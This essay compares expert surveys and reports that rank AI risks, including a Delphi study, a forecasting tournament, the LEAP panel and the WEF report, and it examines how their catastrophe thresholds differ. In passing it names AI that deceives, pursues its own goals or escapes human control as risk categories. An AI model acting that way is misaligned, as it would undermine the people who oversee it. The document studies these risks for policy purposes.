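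Defenders of short lists can reply that other laws already cover these harms. This is convincing for cars, because regulators collect crash reports and oversee recalls, as they did with Waymo's school-bus fault, and a second set of rules from AI companies would add little. It is less convincing for war, where the laws of armed conflict apply but the army that carried out a strike often investigates itself. Existing laws cover political harms only in part. The EU requires the largest online platforms to assess risks to elections, and many countries regulate campaigns, but these rules barely cover a popular AI assistant whose ordinary answers lean towards one party.

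Companies' own rules for users fill some of the gaps. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) brought the company's bans on fake accounts and fabricated news sites into one section, after it found that propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run them. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待 Claude AI 模型* (2026), the company also extended its weapons ban to software that operates weapons, and it now requires a qualified person to watch any dangerous machine that Claude controls and stop it if necessary. However, Anthropic can adjust its rules for some government customers if it thinks the contract and safeguards are good enough, and governments are the customers most likely to use AI in war.

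A second reply is that a threshold needs a test. If a company promised to stop when its models "damaged democracy" but had no way to measure the damage, it could always claim that it hadn't reached the threshold. That is a good reason to want a test, but companies don't hold their biological thresholds to the same standard. OpenAI's depends on whether a model gives "meaningful" help, and Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, similarly complains that DeepMind relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

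Researchers can already measure how far a model shifts people's opinions, but they have no agreed limit on how large a shift is acceptable. Someone would have to decide whether a model that moves opinion by 10 points out of 100 is acceptable and one that moves it by 30 is not, and whether it matters if the model's claims are true. More experiments won't settle these questions, because the answers depend on how much influence over voters a society is willing to let a company have. A parliament has a better claim to set the limit than the company that sells the model.

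## The expert rankings of 2025 and 2026

Several surveys in 2025 and 2026 asked experts which AI threats are most serious for the world. In the largest, 272 specialists in AI risk gave AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks an average 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. Yet AI experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament gave only a 0.35% chance of any AI catastrophe by 2030. Much of the gap arises because a $100 billion loss could count as a catastrophe in the survey, while the tournament required about 800 million deaths. None of these surveys ranked physical harm as a separate category.

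### How the Delphi study worked

A Delphi study surveys experts anonymously in several rounds. Between rounds, they see the group's answers and reasons and may change their own. Anonymity prevents senior experts from swaying the others by rank, which was a danger in the UCL workshop's group discussions.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study run in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. The researchers recruited people with at least two years of relevant work or at least three substantial publications on AI risk, and 214 of the 272 participants finished every round.

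The list of 24 risks came from MIT's AI risk repository. For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The levels were nearly the same as those the MIT tracker uses for incidents.

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations take no additional precautions against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they take cost-effective ones. The researchers deliberately left the precautions vague, so one expert may have imagined a few voluntary tests while another imagined strict new laws.

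Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems that nobody can explain.

### What the experts ranked highest

The next table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Experts | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
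|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI that can deceive, hack or design weapons, whether the harm comes from a criminal, an accident or the system's own aims. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems.

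The order within the table is tentative. The average severities differ by only 0.05 on a five-point scale, and the uncertainty ranges for the chance of catastrophe overlap heavily, at 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks and 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralization.

False information is in the top five only because the researchers sorted the risks by average severity. Experts gave a higher chance of catastrophe to AI that pursues its own goals (about 17%) and to failures of government oversight (about 14%).

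Two risks can have the same average severity even if only one of them could be catastrophic. For example, a risk with an even chance of being substantial (level 3) or severe (level 4) averages 3.5, and so does a risk that is equally likely to land on levels 2, 3, 4 and 5, but only the second could reach catastrophe (level 5). For someone who worries mainly about the worst case, it therefore makes more sense to rank risks by the chance of catastrophe, which puts dangerous capabilities and weapons first.

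The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these figures. If 18 risks of 10% each were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but if they all had the same cause and always occurred together, it would be 10%. The experts didn't estimate how closely the risks are linked, so the study gives no overall figure.

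Experts estimated that precautions would roughly halve the chance of catastrophe from the leading threats. Even with precautions, they put five risks above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. Competitive dynamics had the largest proportional drop in the table. This is a little surprising, since it is hard for any one company to leave a race. One expert thought that small nudges from governments could get rival developers to set shared standards.

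### The separate list of top concerns

The researchers also showed all 24 risks to everyone and asked them to pick the three that concerned them most.

| Risk | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

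"Loss of consensus reality" means that people see such different, personalised information that they no longer agree on basic facts. Three of the five concerns are therefore political. But the experts agreed little, and nearly three-quarters of them left even the top concern off their lists. If they had all picked three risks at random, about 12.5% of them would have chosen each one.

The ranking depends heavily on how the list divides up the risks. Political manipulation appears under at least two headings, disinformation and loss of consensus reality, which split its votes. Between 22.1% and 43.7% of the experts chose at least one of these two, depending on how many chose both. A single heading for both might easily have come first. By contrast, "Weapons and cyberattacks" combines the votes of people who fear a pandemic with those of people who fear a bank hack.

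Over-reliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but only 20th by severity. The experts may have worried about effects that the severity scale doesn't capture well, such as people slowly losing the habit of thinking for themselves. They were also judging risks outside their own fields, where news stories may have influenced their judgments more.

### What counts as a catastrophe

"A 21% chance of catastrophe" covers more than the chance of a million deaths. A harm could also reach the top level by costing more than $100 billion, or through damage of another kind, such as the collapse of democracy around the world.

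Putting a million deaths and $100 billion on the same level values each death at $100,000. At $10 million per life, the value used in earlier examples, a million deaths would equal $10 trillion, so the financial threshold is one hundredth of the threshold for deaths.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, which would have been even easier to reach, and raised it partly because some harms already cost more than that every year.

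Some experts reached the top level by adding up ordinary losses. One wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already do far more than $20 billion of damage a year, which would add up to more than $100 billion over five years. A comment on scams was based on the same reasoning. Another expert pointed out that if a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each were out of work for a year, that would count as catastrophic, even in a future that was good for most people.

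Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a catastrophic outcome as "an event", which suggests a single disaster, so the experts who added up years of losses were answering a different question.

Most experts can't have counted this way, or the averages for cyberattacks would be close to 100%. But a few who did could have raised the averages a lot. Suppose one expert in ten adds up losses and answers 100%, while the other nine picture a single disaster and answer 12%. The median would be 12%, but the average would be 20.8%, almost exactly the published figure for weapons and cyberattacks.

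Other surveys and rules also combine deaths and money, but in very different ways. *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, a question on a prediction market (a website where people bet on future events), explicitly counts each death as $10 million. The next table compares its threshold with five others, including one from a 2026 survey described later in this section.

| Threshold | Deaths | Money | Implied value of one death |
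|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Forecasts made during the virus laboratory trial | 100,000 | $1 trillion | $10 million |
| Prediction market | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| OpenAI's legal framework | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Question on the forecasting site Metaculus | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |
| 2026 panel survey | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

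The implied value of a death is 20,000 times as high in the last row as in the first. Financial harm can dominate the answers when a definition sets a low value on a death, as the Delphi study's does, and physical harm can dominate when the value is high.

This affects how urgent the results are. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research team's summary, says that most established frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". The full study's examples are American safety rules for dams, whose failure can drown people downstream. A 10% chance of a million deaths is plainly intolerable by that standard, while the same chance of losing $100 billion, spread over the whole world and five years, is bad but not obviously as serious.

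### Where physical harm is hidden

The study can't show whether experts fear physical harm more than digital harm, because its weapons category groups malware with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and autonomous drones. The dangerous capabilities category is even broader, and Saeri and colleagues note that AI help with a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both categories.

Each expert gave one set of percentages per risk, covering every kind of harm at once, so nobody can separate deaths from financial losses in the answers. By the panel's average answer, the chance that AI weapons and cyberattacks kill more than a million people by late 2030 is therefore at most 21%, and it could be much lower.

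Physical harm also turns up in unexpected categories. One expert counted deaths from AI-assisted drones in Ukraine under dangerous capabilities. Another put Adam Raine's suicide under competitive dynamics, reasoning that competition pushes companies to build chatbots that keep users engaged. Deaths from wrong diagnoses appeared under lack of transparency, and crashes involving self-driving features under the devaluation of human effort. Each comment is reasonable on its own, but together they make it impossible to work out the panel's overall view of physical harm.

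The researchers could fix much of this by asking separately for the chance of more than 10,000 deaths, the chance of more than $100 billion in losses and the chance of each political outcome. That would take longer, and the experts already had hundreds of boxes to fill in.

### Who answered

People who choose to study AI risk are probably more worried about it than other AI researchers, and those who agree to answer a long survey about it may be even more worried. The team invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Others nominated themselves or came through professional networks. About 79% were in Europe or North America, and only nine said they worked for a leading AI company.

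Letting experts rate only their own fields could raise the numbers further, because people who have spent years studying a danger usually think it is serious. It also makes comparisons between risks less reliable. The 34 people who rated environmental harm may be more pessimistic than the 163 who rated transparency, which would make environmental harm look worse even if each group would have rated the two risks equally.

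*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This is consistent with the suspicion that a panel of risk specialists gives higher risk estimates than AI experts in general would. It doesn't show which group is right, since learning about a danger can make people worry, but people who already worry may also be more likely to study it.

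### Why the forecasting tournament gave lower numbers

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 specialists and superforecasters made predictions about global dangers, argued about them in teams and revised their answers. The institute reported the results in a post written with Hadshar.

| Chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
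|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts (median) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about 61 times the AI experts' figure for 2030 and 2,150 times the superforecasters'. Saeri and colleagues attribute the gap partly to their more lenient definition, but they don't estimate how much of the gap the definition explains.

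Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, or 800 times the Delphi threshold for deaths. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset studied wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that when the death threshold rises 100-fold, about a tenth as many wars reach it. If AI disasters followed the same pattern, raising the threshold 800-fold would divide the 21.5% by about 28. The result is a rough estimate of 0.8%, already close to the AI experts' 0.35%.

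Financial losses could explain the rest of that gap. If half of the 21.5% reflected financial losses rather than deaths, the remaining half would shrink to about 0.4%. The definition can therefore plausibly explain the whole difference between the Delphi panel and the tournament's AI experts.

The definition can't easily explain the superforecasters' 0.01%. By the same rule, their answer implies only about a 0.3% chance of a million deaths, so nearly all of the Delphi panel's 21.5% would have to come from financial and other harms. But AI disasters may not follow the pattern of wars. If their likelihood fell more steeply as death tolls rose, the definition would explain more of the gap.

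The two projects also summarised their answers differently. The Delphi study reports averages, while the tournament reports medians. And the tournament's forecasts predate ChatGPT.

Saeri and colleagues cite the Metaculus question as evidence that their results agree with forecasting sites "within an order of magnitude". This is weak support. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a 2% forecast would agree with a 20% one. The threshold in the Metaculus question is also only 1,000 deaths, a thousandth of the Delphi threshold.

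### What experts and forecasters disagree about

The tournament's participants disagreed about how AI could kill so many people. Sceptics thought that the logistics would be extremely difficult, that people would defend themselves, and that governments would keep AI away from critical systems. The more worried participants listed possible methods, including engineered viruses and attacks on supply chains, and expected people to put AI in charge of critical systems because it would be so efficient. They added that an AI might need to succeed only once.

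More discussion may not settle this disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people worked together to find out why they disagreed. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other.

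The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions from 2022 that had answers by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Superforecasters have a better record on short-term questions about politics and economics, which is a reason to trust their low risk estimates, but both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%, but AI won gold in July 2025.

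That record is a poor guide to forecasts of catastrophes, which nobody can score until one happens or many decades pass. The tournament tried to get around this by rewarding participants for predicting one another's answers. Those who did this best gave lower estimates, with a median of 0.001% by 2030 among the top fifth of superforecasters. But people can accurately predict each other's opinions even when those opinions are wrong. The superforecasters did better mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and many of them already knew each other's views.

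Participants thought an AI catastrophe was unlikely but still treated AI as important. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among global dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share, although the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely to cause a catastrophe by 2100. They probably thought AI safety was underfunded. The same people can therefore rank dangers differently by likelihood and by funding priority.

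### A newer survey, from May and June 2026

The Delphi panel gave its last answers in November 2025, before the Minab strike, the attack on Hugging Face and the rise in AI-assisted hacking in autumn 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the newest comparable survey. It questioned the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public who are surveyed repeatedly over three years (Forecasting Research Institute, *Introducing LEAP*). The panel answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026, after Minab but before the Hugging Face attack. There seems to be no similar survey from after July.

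LEAP asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The superforecasters were very sceptical about the largest disasters, but they thought this smaller one slightly more likely than the experts did. Most people in both groups expect AI to cause serious harm, but the groups disagree about how severe it could be.

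The forecasters also ranked the ways such an event could happen:

- The most common answers were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks.
- Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next.
- Transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon formed a lower group.

This is the closest these surveys come to ranking physical dangers, and it differs from the lists that AI companies use. Infrastructure errors, which are accidents, and military systems, which the companies' frameworks mostly leave out, both ranked above deliberate weaponization. The low death threshold helps explain this. Fifty people could die in a train crash or one badly chosen air strike, whereas the companies' biological thresholds concern attacks that could kill thousands.

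By February 2026 the Minab strike had already killed more than 150 people. A forecaster who counted it would have to put the probability at 100%, so the median forecaster evidently did not, presumably because AI's share of the blame is disputed.

The survey also suggests that the definition does not explain all of the Delphi panel's high numbers. LEAP's forecasters gave a one-in-four chance that the event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Multiplying that by 62% gives about 16% for the experts. The Delphi panel gave more than 20% for each of two separate risks by late 2030, although its threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher and its financial threshold was the same. Adding up losses over several years, reporting averages instead of medians and recruiting worried people could all have contributed to the panel's higher numbers.

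### Comparing the three kinds of harm with LEAP's figures

The panel answered most questions under two scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

| Forecast (median expert) | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
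| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

For political harm, the panel considered how many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. China and Russia already are, according to the Economist Intelligence Unit's index. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would join them.

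These forecasts can replace the invented numbers in the first section's comparison of fraud with a mass-casualty attack. If losses rise steadily between the years that LEAP asked about, the experts' forecasts imply total cybercrime losses from 2026 to 2030 of about $170 billion with slow progress and $240 billion with rapid progress. The next table compares these losses with the catastrophe forecasts, using the minimum toll of 800 million deaths and a value of $10 million per life.

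| Source of the forecast | Chance by 2030 | Expected deaths | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 8 million | $80 trillion |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 2.8 million | $28 trillion |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 640,000 | $6.4 trillion |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 80,000 | $800 billion |
| Top fifth of those superforecasters | 0.001% | 8,000 | $80 billion |

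The physical catastrophe has a higher expected harm than cybercrime in every row but the last. The comparison is rough, because the FBI counts only American victims who report their losses, and much of that crime would happen without AI. Still, as in the invented example, the answer depends mostly on a probability that nobody can measure precisely.

The table also leaves out benefits. In LEAP's next round, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the panel expected rapid progress to prevent over a million deaths from disease and add ten years to life expectancy. The same progress also raises the risk of catastrophe, so a government that slowed AI to avoid the harm would lose some of these benefits.

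Forecasts like these can quickly become outdated. The median LEAP expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI model's release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order didn't count as restricting a release, because the models were already out, but it came much closer to doing so than most of the panel would have expected that month.

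### The World Economic Forum's ranking

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, published in January 2026, compares AI with other kinds of global risk. More than 1,300 experts answered the survey it is based on.

| Risk | Rank over two years (to 2028) | Rank over ten years (to 2036) |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 |
| Cyber insecurity | 6 | Not compared here |
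| Disruptions to critical infrastructure | 22 | 23 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 30 | 5 |

Unlike the 2023 rankings, this survey asked the same people about two periods. Harm from AI climbed 25 places between the two lists, more than any other risk, while misinformation barely moved. The length of the period seems to affect the ranking of AI's other harms much more than that of misinformation.

The World Economic Forum suggests that "Adverse outcomes of AI" ranks 30th because respondents either see the harm as distant or count it under other risks, such as armed conflict and misinformation. The ranking therefore doesn't show that experts think AI will be nearly harmless until 2028. Respondents would probably count a drone strike under armed conflict and an AI-assisted break-in under cyber insecurity, which leaves only the remaining harms under "Adverse outcomes of AI". The misinformation category,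 in contrast, is too broad, since it includes lies that people spread without any AI.

AI also ranked eighth on a third list, for 2026 alone, compared with 30th for 2028, but the two lists were based on different questions. For 2026, respondents picked the one risk most likely to set off a global crisis, and 4% picked AI. For 2028, they rated the severity of every risk. A small group of very worried people can lift a risk on the first kind of list, but they have little effect on the second if everyone else gives the risk a low score.

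The Forum's survey has no separate category for physical harm from AI, so it can't be used to rank that harm against other harms. It is mainly useful here for comparing AI risks with other global risks. For the next two years, respondents ranked economic confrontation between countries above every AI-related risk, and for the next ten years they ranked extreme weather first.

### Weighing evidence without a ranking

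The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, describes risks without scoring or ranking them. For each risk, it covers how the harm could happen, how good the evidence is, what has changed since the previous edition and what is still unknown.

Bengio and colleagues find that current AI systems lack the abilities that loss of control would require, that some of those abilities are improving, and that experts disagree sharply about how likely loss of control is. A reader learns much more from these findings than from a single number, and can see which new fact would change the assessment.

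The approach also avoids the Delphi study's problem with money and deaths, because nobody has to rate a stolen pension and an epidemic on the same scale. It makes disagreement visible too, whereas an average of 21% in the Delphi results could mean that everyone thinks the chance is about one in five, or that a few people are nearly certain and the rest are doubtful.

But a government can't decide what to fund from a description alone. Officials with money for one new programme still have to compare fraud, for which the evidence is good, with an engineered epidemic, for which it is mostly indirect. Without a ranking, they may choose the threat with the best evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this difficulty an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work, but the harm may already have happened if they wait for proof.
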